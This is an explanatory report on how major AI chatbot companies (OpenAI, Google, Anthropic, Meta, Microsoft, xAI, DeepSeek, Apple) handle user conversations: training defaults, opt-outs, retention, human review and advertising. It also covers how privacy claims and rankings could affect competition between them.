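# Privacy claims and competition among AI companies

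## What AI companies do with user data, and how it could affect competition

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run mostly on company servers. A language model there generates a reply to each message a user sends, and the company can keep copies of both. Each company publishes rules about what it does with those copies, and some advertise their rules as a reason to choose their product over a rival's. Whether these privacy claims help or hurt a company depends first on how it handles users' conversations.

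In the United States, the law gives AI companies considerable freedom in how they use personal data. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) includes a statement from Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology. He pointed out that the country has no general privacy law and that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, protects only data held by certain parties, such as doctors and insurers. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a symptom typed into a chatbot. Some states protect more data, and OpenAI accepts in its *Health Privacy Notice* that some of what it collects may count as consumer health data under Washington and Nevada statutes. For the most part, though, users rely on what the companies have promised.

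### One message, from typing to deletion

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis compared the policies and screens of five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, he gives an example of what people confide. A man writes, "I've been having headaches and nausea for three weeks," then says that he is terrified and hasn't told his wife.

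OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on September 10, 2026, says the company collects prompts and uploaded files, along with the user's internet address, device, rough location, time of use, and the name and date of birth in the account. At this stage, OpenAI offers disclosure through the policy. A company can promise restraint in collection only if it receives less data in the first place. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* explains that Apple does this for requests a phone can handle by itself.

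An ordinary chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI encrypts the chat, which protects it from thieves and eavesdroppers but not from OpenAI, whose systems have to read the text to answer it. Users can choose a temporary chat instead, which OpenAI says on a help page will not appear in their history, create memories or be used to train models, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

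Next comes safety screening, which benefits the user very little. In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services for fraud, illegality and misuse. A message about despair or drugs might set off a filter, though one about headaches probably won't. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company deletes an ordinary chat from its back-end systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the numerical scores from the screening for up to seven. Flagging is also a separate route into training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists flagged chats, alongside the chats that users have agreed to share, as material for models that detect misuse.

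A person may also read the message. OpenAI says authorised staff and outside contractors may access a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Google makes a similar request in its privacy notice for Gemini, and Christakis found that only Gemini, of the five, had a prominent warning of this kind in the product itself.

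Reporters have since documented examples of the fourth reason. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those conversations contained sensitive personal details. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, added that under a ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data must inform users. Smith (2025) reported a similar practice at Meta, where contract workers who reviewed chats told Business Insider that users shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

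A company can also use the conversation to train a later model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations "unless you opt out". Users can opt out in the settings, but doing so protects less than it appears to. Christakis found that at least two of the five providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer override the opt-out for the entire conversation, without warning the user. Anthropic tells users who turn training off that their data will remain in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained.

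For health conversations in particular, OpenAI changed its promise twice in 2026:

- In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health, with its own memories, and said that conversations there would not train the company's foundation models.
- In July the company moved the feature into ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the training ban to any conversation that used a person's connected medical records, "regardless of the model-training setting".
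- In the privacy notice of November 19, the ban covers the synced records themselves. Conversations that refer to them may now improve the models, depending on the user's settings.

Someone who connected their records in August, relying on the July post, would therefore have to check a setting in December to keep new conversations out of training. The sender with the headaches connected no records, so the July protection never covered him and the ordinary rules applied to his message throughout.

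If memory is on, ChatGPT may also record the headaches and use that information weeks later when he asks about exercise. In the January design, health memories never left the health space. Under the November notice, conversations that use connected records can create memories that personalise later chats, unless the user turns memory off or opens a temporary chat. Christakis treats memory as a separate problem because companies can use a store of facts about one person for training and advertising, litigants can demand it, and hackers can steal it.

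OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that no ad will appear near a conversation about personal health, and that advertisers will receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. It is less clear whether a user who discusses a health problem one day and asks about mattresses the next could see ads influenced by the earlier chat. OpenAI lists past chats and memory among the signals that help select ads when personalisation is on. It states no exception there for health conversations, although it does rule out targeting ads based on synced medical records. Christakis notes that Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign to tell television viewers that Claude carries no ads.

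Finally, when the sender deletes the chat, it disappears from his account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and for anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. A court can therefore require OpenAI to keep a deleted chat, a possibility the company had to address on a page about The New York Times's demands for user data. Christakis found that chats reviewed by humans can also be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them.

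### Defaults and tiers

Much of what a company does with user data depends on its default settings, which apply to everyone who never changes them. Under an opt-out default, the company uses the data unless the person turns that use off, while under opt-in it must get agreement first. OpenAI has used both for personalised ads. Christakis reports that personalised ads were on from the start in the American test, whereas Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a rollout in which the company asks people before personalisation begins.

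Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. In 2025 Anthropic showed existing Claude users a pop-up about training and told them that after October 8 they would have to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic says it trains on chats that users have chosen to share. Christakis counts this as training by default, and writes that Anthropic had been the last major company holding out against it. Opting out can also affect more than training. Gemini users who turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop training on their chats generally lose their saved chats too.

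AI companies also treat consumer and business data differently. A contract, rather than OpenAI's privacy policy, governs the content that OpenAI processes for business customers. The company commits to not training on business data by default, and it lets customers on some plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, decide how long it keeps their data. Certain customers get zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has responded. This makes safety screening harder because there is no stored copy to examine. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI previewed in August to monitor for risky activity without keeping the text.

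A work account is not necessarily a better choice for the man with the headaches, because the business contract protects the organisation that signs it. OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that administrators of a business account may be able to see its users' content, and he may especially not want his employer to read what he writes.

### How a privacy claim could change a company's position

Competitive standing here means a company's share of users, ability to charge, hold on business customers and access to markets, relative to its rivals. Each has effects that outsiders can measure. Surveys and app downloads, for example, indicate user share. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that, in a January 2026 US survey, 84% of people who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini. These figures total 133%, so at least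 33% of the group used both. This overlap matters when testing the effect of privacy on competition, because a user worried about privacy can keep using one service for recipes but ask another about symptoms, and a count of users would not show this change.

Prices and the proportion of users who pay show a company's ability to charge. The contracts it wins, renews and loses show how strong its hold on business customers is. Market access means where a company is allowed to offer a product, or is willing to risk offering it. For example, OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the January launch of its health feature. The announcement gives no reason, and privacy law is only one possible explanation.

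A privacy claim can win or lose customers only if it meets four conditions. First, it must differ from what rivals claim. All five companies that Christakis studied promise in some form not to sell user data, so that promise gives customers no reason to prefer one of them to another. Second, people must notice the claim, which is more likely with a Super Bowl commercial than with a retention schedule on a help page. Third, they must believe it, which is hard when they can't see what happens to data on the company's servers and the company can change its terms. Fourth, the belief must affect which product they use, whether they pay, or what they sign.

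A privacy claim wins users only if they notice it, believe it, and switch products because of it, and even modest losses at each step add up quickly. If, hypothetically, 30% of users noticed a distinctive claim, half of those believed it, and one in ten of the believers switched, the company would gain 1.5% of those users. Strong concern about privacy in a survey may therefore produce no visible change in market share.

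The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they do to protect it. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). They found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT.

Privacy claims can also affect competition in two ways that don't depend on users' choices. First, a claim can create legal liability, because a regulator or court may hold the company to it even if no customer read it. The resulting fine, order or ban can affect the company's finances or its access to a market. Second, a claim can limit the data a company has to work with. If the company promises not to train on chats, it gives up material that OpenAI, for one, says makes its models more accurate and better at solving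 users' problems. If it promises to forget what users tell it, it gives up some of the memory that makes a chatbot more useful to returning customers, and that they would lose by moving to a rival.

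## How the main companies' data policies compare

Two academic studies compare the companies' rules in detail. Both analyse what companies have published, so they can show what a company permits itself to do but not whether it keeps to those limits.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers, based at Stanford, began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected any further documents they reached through the sign-up process, chat window and settings. One researcher coded each document by hand and another checked the coding.

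Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which all six companies must obey when they serve Californians. The act gives people the right to know what a company has collected about them, to correct or delete it, to stop its sale, and to limit the use of sensitive details such as health data. It wasn't written with model training in mind, so the team added categories for training.

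Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they were between February 1 and 23, 2026. He left out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products, and he would have had to map those products' data flows too. He paid more attention than the Stanford team to what users see on screen, including warnings, switches and each switch's default setting.

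Christakis's study records vague wording as vague, while King and colleagues' study assumes that a company which says it "may" train on something does so, unless the company explicitly rules this out. This is sensible for a cautious user, but it gives a company with loosely drafted policies the same mark as one that openly admits the practice.

The Stanford team needed 28 documents to answer fairly basic questions. For OpenAI alone they used six: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. In nearly every case, a secondary document described practices that the main policy left out, although under the CCPA a privacy policy is supposed to be comprehensive. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not when they issue or edit a secondary document. In November 2026, OpenAI narrowed its promise about medical records in one such document,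 its health notice.

### Training by default, and the price of opting out

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

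Christakis found that training was on by default at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek's policy allows training, but he could not find a clear account of the default in its public material. OpenAI states its default most plainly. Its *Data controls in ChatGPT* tells people with personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans that "data sharing is enabled by default".

The companies differ in what users give up by opting out. OpenAI users give up very little. They keep their chat history when they turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and there is no stated penalty for doing so. King and colleagues object to the setting's name, which they think is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing.

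Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Gemini saves chats and whether Google can use them to improve its models, so users who want to keep their chats must also allow this use. With the setting off, Google stores new chats for up to 72 hours. Outside the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, turning it off also disables features that depend on saved chats, such as personalisation. Christakis recommends separating chat history from training, and OpenAI's setting suggests that a company can do so and still offer a working product.

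X and the standalone Grok site have separate opt-out controls, so Grok users have to find the one for the version they use. In January 2026, X revised its terms of service to claim a licence over prompts and outputs "for any purpose", including AI training. According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out, which X still offers. DeepSeek tells users they can opt out but doesn't clearly explain how.

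Meta's American users have the least choice. According to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, Meta is the only service in its comparison without a simple switch for opting out of training. Microsoft has one for personal Copilot accounts, though training is on by default there too.

Even a successful opt-out has exceptions. Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, one thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release a whole conversation for training. OpenAI still had this rule in August 2026. Weaker versions of it are more common than his count of "at least two" implies. Google promises not to train on the chats of people who turn Keep Activity off, but only if they submit no feedback. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared Anthropic's old and new policies for Open Terms Archive and found that Anthropic may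 also process content that opted-out users report through its feedback tools.

OpenAI has since added a different kind of exception. During sessions in Daybreak, one of its "Trusted Access" programmes for more sensitive work, OpenAI may train on a person's content even when the main setting is off. The company says it does this to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Voice conversations and the full working environments of Codex, its coding tool, have their own training controls, so a user who wants to refuse all training has several settings to check.

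### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic was the only large developer that did not train on users' conversations by default. According to King and colleagues, its policy said it would train on conversations only if the user had "explicitly opted in", while Christakis says it did not train on consumer chats unless the user submitted feedback. Christakis adds that this default had become a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy.

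Anthropic announced the new arrangement on August 28, 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice for users, who could let the company train on their conversations to help it improve Claude and guard against scams and abuse. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when used through those accounts. It did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were also exempt.

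Anthropic also raised the time it could keep data to five years for users who allowed training, and left it at 30 days for those who refused. These limits apply to Anthropic's back-end systems, and Christakis notes that they don't affect whether users can still open their old chats. Deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period and keeps the conversation out of future training. Anthropic also extended the period to five years for feedback on Claude's answers. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed, so a conversation from the spring of 2025 could come under them only if the user sent another message in it.

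Sources differ on whether Anthropic's new policy was opt-in or opt-out. King and colleagues say in their main text that Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out, but they say the reverse in a footnote. The correct term depends on what people saw on the screen.

Existing users saw a pop-up about the updated terms, with an Accept button and a switch labelled "Help improve Claude" that was already on. ICAI told readers in *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* to turn the switch off before they clicked Accept, and the law firm Goldfarb gave its clients similar advice in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users met the same choice during sign-up and also had to turn the switch off to refuse. The deadline for existing users was at first September 28, but Anthropic's announcement now gives October 8. After that date, they had to choose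 before they could go on using Claude.

Anthropic's description is right on one important point, which is that the company did not start training on data from people who ignored the notice. Those who left the pop-up unanswered had not accepted the new terms, and after the deadline they lost access to Claude until they decided. Everyone who used Claude after that must have seen the screen, whereas a ChatGPT user can go for years without opening the data settings.

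The Stanford description is right about users who pressed Accept without reading, as people usually do with updated terms. They gave permission to train and agreed to five-year retention. Under an opt-in, the same click would have left training off, so Anthropic had adopted an opt-out default, though it made everyone look at the setting once. Christakis calls it one of the more visible opt-outs among the five services, which seems fair.

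The change removed the largest difference in training policy between the major American chatbots. It also showed that within about six weeks a company can abandon a privacy position that customers value, using a notice and a button.

### What else goes into the training data

Chats often include images and files. OpenAI says it may use both to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. King and colleagues found that Google may also train on uploaded files. Microsoft says it does not train on the contents of uploaded files, and that it blurs faces in images before using them.

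Companies with many products can also train AI on data from people's use of those products. In the policies that King and colleagues coded, Microsoft said it used data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with ads. Meta said it used posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. According to the paper's abstract, four of the six companies appear to train on data from their other products, but the paper's table of training sources confirms only Google, Meta and Microsoft. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a public summary of the research, names Amazon as the fourth company that merges chats with information from its other products. Anthropic and OpenAI had much less data from other products to merge when the team coded the policies in 2025.

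The finding on children also needs some unpacking. King and colleagues report that four of the six appear to train on children's chats, but the four are not alike:

- Google allowed training on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.
- Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no stated policy on the question. The researchers inferred that all three probably train on teenagers' chats by default, because they accept users from 13 and don't treat them differently. For Amazon even the age limit is uncertain, since the paper's table records that it does not allow accounts for minors.

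Later evidence supports the inference about OpenAI. The company now says that a parent or guardian can manage whether chats from a teenager's linked account are used to improve its models. Microsoft accepted users under 18 but said that it did not train on their data. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it didn't verify ages.

Companies may remove personal details from data before training on it. In May 2025, only Microsoft told users which identifying details it removed from their chats, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Since then, OpenAI has said it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets, and Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that it filters or obscures sensitive data. Unlike Microsoft, neither lists what it removes.

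Cleaning matters because models can memorise their training data. Christakis cites an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Yale gave models sentences from well-known novels and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. A private chat is much harder to extract than a bestseller because an attacker has no opening line to start from. Christakis adds that publicly documented leaks of identifiable chats from models appear limited, so the risk to any one user looks small. But no company in his study guarantees that a model won't repeat what it learned from a consumer's conversation.

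### How long chats last, and who can read them

According to the Stanford team's summary table, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep chats indefinitely, while Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not. Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that all six appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations and quality checks. Both statements can be true if the table refers to ordinary chats, but "indefinitely" still describes very different arrangements.

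OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. Archiving a chat does not delete it, according to the company's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. Under the policy that King and colleagues quote, Meta keeps information for "as long as we need it" to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, so Meta decides when to stop keeping it.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. It keeps copies of chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, regardless of that setting and even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years, and these too can remain after the user deletes them. Christakis found no separate retention period for reviewed chats at OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek.

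All five companies in the study reserve the right to let people read conversations. They describe the readers as authorised staff or contractors with limited access, and OpenAI adds that it logs every instance. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review, which helps, but the text can still identify the user. King and colleagues note that Business Insider reporters investigating Meta's contractors identified at least one user from the chat data they were shown.

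None of the five companies notifies users when a reviewer opens one of their conversations, and users have no other way to find out. For most chats, probably nobody has. Christakis proposes telling users when a company escalates a chat for review, where feasible, or giving them a log of who has had access.

### "No sale" promises and advertising

Christakis considers the promise not to sell user data genuine but narrower than it sounds. The promises mostly follow the definitions in American state privacy laws, where selling means giving data to another company that may use it for its own purposes. A chatbot company can still pass conversations to cloud hosts, analytics firms, customer-support services and outside reviewers who work on its instructions. Much of this sharing is ordinary, and some of it protects users, as when a contractor audits safety. Christakis objects that users can't tell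 which of these firms see the actual text of a chat and which receive only a redacted version.

The promise not to sell data also does not cover sharing within a large company, because such sharing is not a sale. Gemini can exchange data with Gmail, Google Photos, Maps and other services, and Google warns that this data may concern sensitive topics such as race, religion and health. X may share Grok conversations with xAI, which bought X in March 2025.

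A company can make money from user data through advertising without selling the data. OpenAI and Meta both keep the conversation, decide which ad suits the user, and charge the advertiser for the space.

If a user turns ad personalisation off, OpenAI stops using other chats to choose ads but still uses the current conversation. People on the Free plan can avoid ads altogether by accepting fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that personalised ads were not initially available when OpenAI brought advertising to the European Economic Area and Switzerland in 2026.

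Meta went further, announcing in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta offered no separate setting to keep AI chats from being used this way. It said it would not show people ads based on conversations about their religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The initial launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

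Meta's promise not to use certain topics to target ads limits the data it can draw on, whereas OpenAI's promise not to place ads near conversations about personal health limits where ads can appear. Stanford HAI gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinner recipes, a request that could reveal a medical condition. Meta's exclusion protects this person only if its systems recognise the request as being about health as well as food.

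The other companies had not put ads in their chatbots when Christakis surveyed them. Google said that it did not use Gemini conversations to show ads, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, but Christakis found no sign of ads in Grok chats six months later. DeepSeek's policy ruled out using personal data for targeted ads.

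### The eight companies side by side

The table shows the rules for ordinary consumer accounts and the date of the policies used for each company. OpenAI's row is based on its help pages from late 2026. The rows for Google, xAI and DeepSeek are based mainly on the study by Christakis, and those for Meta and Microsoft mainly on Tom's Guide and the study by King and colleagues. Apple's row covers the models it runs itself and is based on its published statements, as reported in both studies.

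| Company and date | Trains on chats by default? | Opt-out | Retention | Human review | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Aug–Nov 2026) | Yes | Yes, and history stays; feedback and Daybreak sessions are exceptions | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | Ads on Free and Go; past chats can inform them |
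| Google (Feb 2026; retention May 2025) | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Yes, but the user loses saved chats | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes, after detaching the chat from the account | None in Gemini; chats not used for ads |
| Anthropic (Aug 2025–Feb 2026) | Yes, unless the user turns off a switch shown at sign-up | Yes, and history stays; flagged chats and feedback are exceptions | 30 days, or 5 years with training on; flagged chats up to 2 years | Yes, after detaching the chat from the user's ID | None |
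| Meta (May 2025; ads Dec 2025) | Yes | No simple switch for US users | As long as Meta needs it | Yes, by contractors, according to press reports | Chats personalise ads, apart from listed sensitive topics |
| Microsoft (May 2025, with later check of training settings) | Yes, for personal Copilot accounts | Yes | Not indefinite | Not specified in the policies studied | Interactions with Microsoft ads feed AI training |
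| xAI (Feb 2026) | Yes | Yes, with separate controls on X and Grok's own site; feedback is an exception | Deleted and private chats go within about 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, by authorised staff | None disclosed in Grok chats; X carries ads |
| DeepSeek (Feb 2026) | Policy permits it; default unclear | Stated, but not clearly explained | No clear period for reviewed chats | Yes, by authorised staff | Policy rules out targeted ads |
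| Apple (2024) | No | Not needed | Apple's servers do not store requests | Designed so that Apple cannot read requests | Requests used only to produce the answer |

Apple is the clear outlier. King and colleagues note that it doesn't train its AI on user data, and it relies on private processing, which uses servers built so that the operator cannot read or keep the data they handle.

The remaining companies have similar terms. They train on consumer chats unless the user objects, or reserve the right to do so, and most exempt business customers. Those that offer an opt-out keep exceptions for safety or feedback. Most disclose that people may read some conversations. A company that advertised any of these terms as a special protection would be describing a common practice.

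How much the remaining differences matter depends on whether a user changes the settings. For someone who never opens them, the companies' training policies are nearly the same, and the main difference is advertising. Meta and OpenAI let past conversations influence the ads a person sees, while Google and Anthropic have said that they do not. Someone who changes every available setting can get fairly similar protection from training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google requires that person to give up saved chats, and Meta offers users in the United States no simple way to refuse training.

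The companies also differ in how long they keep chats, both ordinary ones and those that a reviewer has read or a safety filter has flagged. If the user never deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI keeps it indefinitely, Google deletes it after 18 months by default, and Anthropic keeps it on its back end for a period that depends on whether the user has the training setting on. These differences are the hardest to discover because the retention periods are listed on help pages that few people visit, whereas the advertising difference is visible on screen.

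## How data policies are described to the public

Few people will look up a retention period on a help page, and Cawley's *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (2026) suggests that the main policies aren't much easier to get through. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), which compares 13 chatbots, found that every company's policy required a college graduate's reading level. It used the Dale-Chall formula, which combines sentence length with the share of unfamiliar words.

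Most people learn about a company's data practices from sources such as commercials, headlines, rankings and app store labels. These are much shorter than the company's privacy policy, and the people who write them decide which of the policy's conditions to leave out.

### Ads in ChatGPT, and how rivals answered

When OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, it told users that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Under the heading "Your chats stay private", it explained that advertisers never see conversations or personal details and receive only totals. This limits what advertisers can see, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using the conversations itself. The company said in the same announcement that it would match ads to the topic of a chat, to past chats and to the ads a person had interacted with before.

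OpenAI made some of its promises more firmly than others. It said that independent answers, private conversations and user control "will always remain true". But it prefaced its bans on showing ads to under-18s, and near topics such as health and politics, with "During our test", and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. OpenAI still promises on its help page to keep ads away from conversations about personal health, though in its February announcement it did not commit to doing so after the test.

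Journalists then shortened these statements again. One headline, *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, presents both of OpenAI's promises as established facts. In August, Help Net Security wrote in a summary of its own report that ChatGPT picks ads from the current topic, "not your past chats or memories". In the full article, it added that this applies only until the user agrees to personalised ads. According to Christakis, personalisation was on for American users from the start of the test, so any of them who read only the summary would have been misled.

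Anthropic responded before the test started, publishing *Claude is a space to think* on February 4. The post promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers or place products in them. Its argument is mostly about incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no ads to sell can look for the cause, whereas one that depends on ads also has an incentive to sell something. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer. It concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but says advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

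Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials played on the fear of a chatbot that works a sales pitch into its advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them funny but "so clearly dishonest". He had a point, since OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from answers. Anthropic's blog post is fairer to OpenAI because, unlike the commercials, it treats separate ads as a different case and explains what is wrong with them, but far more people will have seen the commercials.

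OpenAI's position has changed most since then, at least in scale. In March, shortly before it took ads outside the United States, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without naming the metrics or giving figures. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a visual ad format, along with more tools and partnerships to help advertisers see which ads lead to sales. Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

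This growth fits Anthropic's prediction that advertising would spread, but it is not evidence that ads have begun to affect ChatGPT's answers, which was the more alarming suggestion in the commercials.

Anthropic's pledge had the same wording in October 2026 as in February, including the line that the company would explain itself if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". Google committed to less. Hassabis said in January that Google had no plans for ads in Gemini, which left the company free to make such plans later without breaking a promise.

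### What "no ads" leaves out

A company can keep ads out of a chatbot and still train on people's chats or let staff read them. Anthropic trains on chats and lets staff read them, within the limits described earlier, but doesn't mention either practice in its post about ads. In that post, Anthropic says it analysed conversations with Claude, using a method it describes as keeping the data private and anonymous, and found that an appreciable portion were sensitive or deeply personal. Anthropic could use the same conversations to train its next model unless those users had turned off the training setting.

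ChatGPT Plus has the same gap. The plan has no ads, but OpenAI trains on subscribers' chats by default, as it does on the Free plan, and its staff and contractors may read them for the usual reasons. A subscriber who upgraded to avoid ads would be wrong to assume that training had stopped too. Customers need a business plan to get both protections by default.

A promise not to show ads also leaves room for shopping. Anthropic says it wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for people, and it already lets them connect outside services such as Canva and Figma. Its rule is that the user, rather than an advertiser, should start these interactions, which seems sensible. But a user who asks Claude to book a hotel will presumably have to share some details with the hotel, and a promise about ads doesn't cover what the hotel does with them.

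The Super Bowl campaign made one claim about Claude, which was true and distinguished it from ChatGPT. Viewers may mistake that claim for one about privacy in general, where the two companies' consumer terms are much more similar.

### Incogni's single score

Privacy rankings are meant to give an overall verdict, which a slogan can't. For its ranking, Incogni's researchers studied policies and app-store listings between June 15 and July 6, 2026. They scored each chatbot from 0 (most private) to 1 (least private) on 11 criteria, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results, so a low total means low risk. Incogni's staff chose the weights based on how important they thought each criterion was.

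A chatbot can receive up to 23 points across three groups of criteria: 9 for what happens to conversations, 8 for poor transparency, and 6 for the other personal data its maker gathers and shares.

Vibe, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, came first, and ChatGPT came second. Even these two had around 12 risk points each, about half of the points available. Most of the others had only slightly more, around 14, while Copilot, Meta AI and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 16 or more.

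With gaps this small, the weights matter a great deal. Incogni found that Vibe did better than ChatGPT on data collection, that ChatGPT did better on transparency, and that the two were close on the handling of conversations. The shares of maximum risk in this table are invented, but they fit that pattern and give totals of about 12:

| | Conversations | Transparency | Data collection | Total with weights 9, 8, 6 | Total with weights 9, 10, 4 |
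|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe (assumed) | 40% | 65% | 50% | 11.80 | 12.10 |
| ChatGPT (assumed) | 45% | 50% | 70% | 12.25 | 11.85 |

With Incogni's weights, Vibe beats ChatGPT by 0.45 points. Moving about 1.3 points of weight from data collection to transparency would produce a tie, and moving two would put ChatGPT ahead by 0.25.

How much weight transparency deserves may depend on the user. Incogni defends its emphasis on transparency by saying that people can at least make an informed decision about a company that uses their data heavily and admits it. That's reasonable for someone who is still choosing a chatbot, but transparency helps much less if every chatbot that person would consider uses data in the same way. A user who mainly fears a leak would presumably care more about how much data the company holds.

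Incogni agrees with the academic comparisons on most of the basic facts. It found that companies usually train on consumer chats by default and exempt business customers, that users who opt out in Gemini lose their saved chats, and that Meta never properly explains how to object. It describes the other controls more favorably. Incogni lists both Grok and DeepSeek as having a simple switch "with no trade-off", while Christakis found separate controls for Grok on X and on its own site, and no clear instructions from DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have improved its instructions between February and the summer. Incogni's account of the opt-outs omits the rule that a thumbs-up can release a whole ChatGPT conversation for training.

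Incogni ranked OpenAI first for transparency, largely because of its extensive FAQ pages. King and colleagues, by contrast, counted such pages against the companies, which can edit them without telling anyone. Both judgements seem right, since the FAQ pages are easier to read but harder to rely on a year later.

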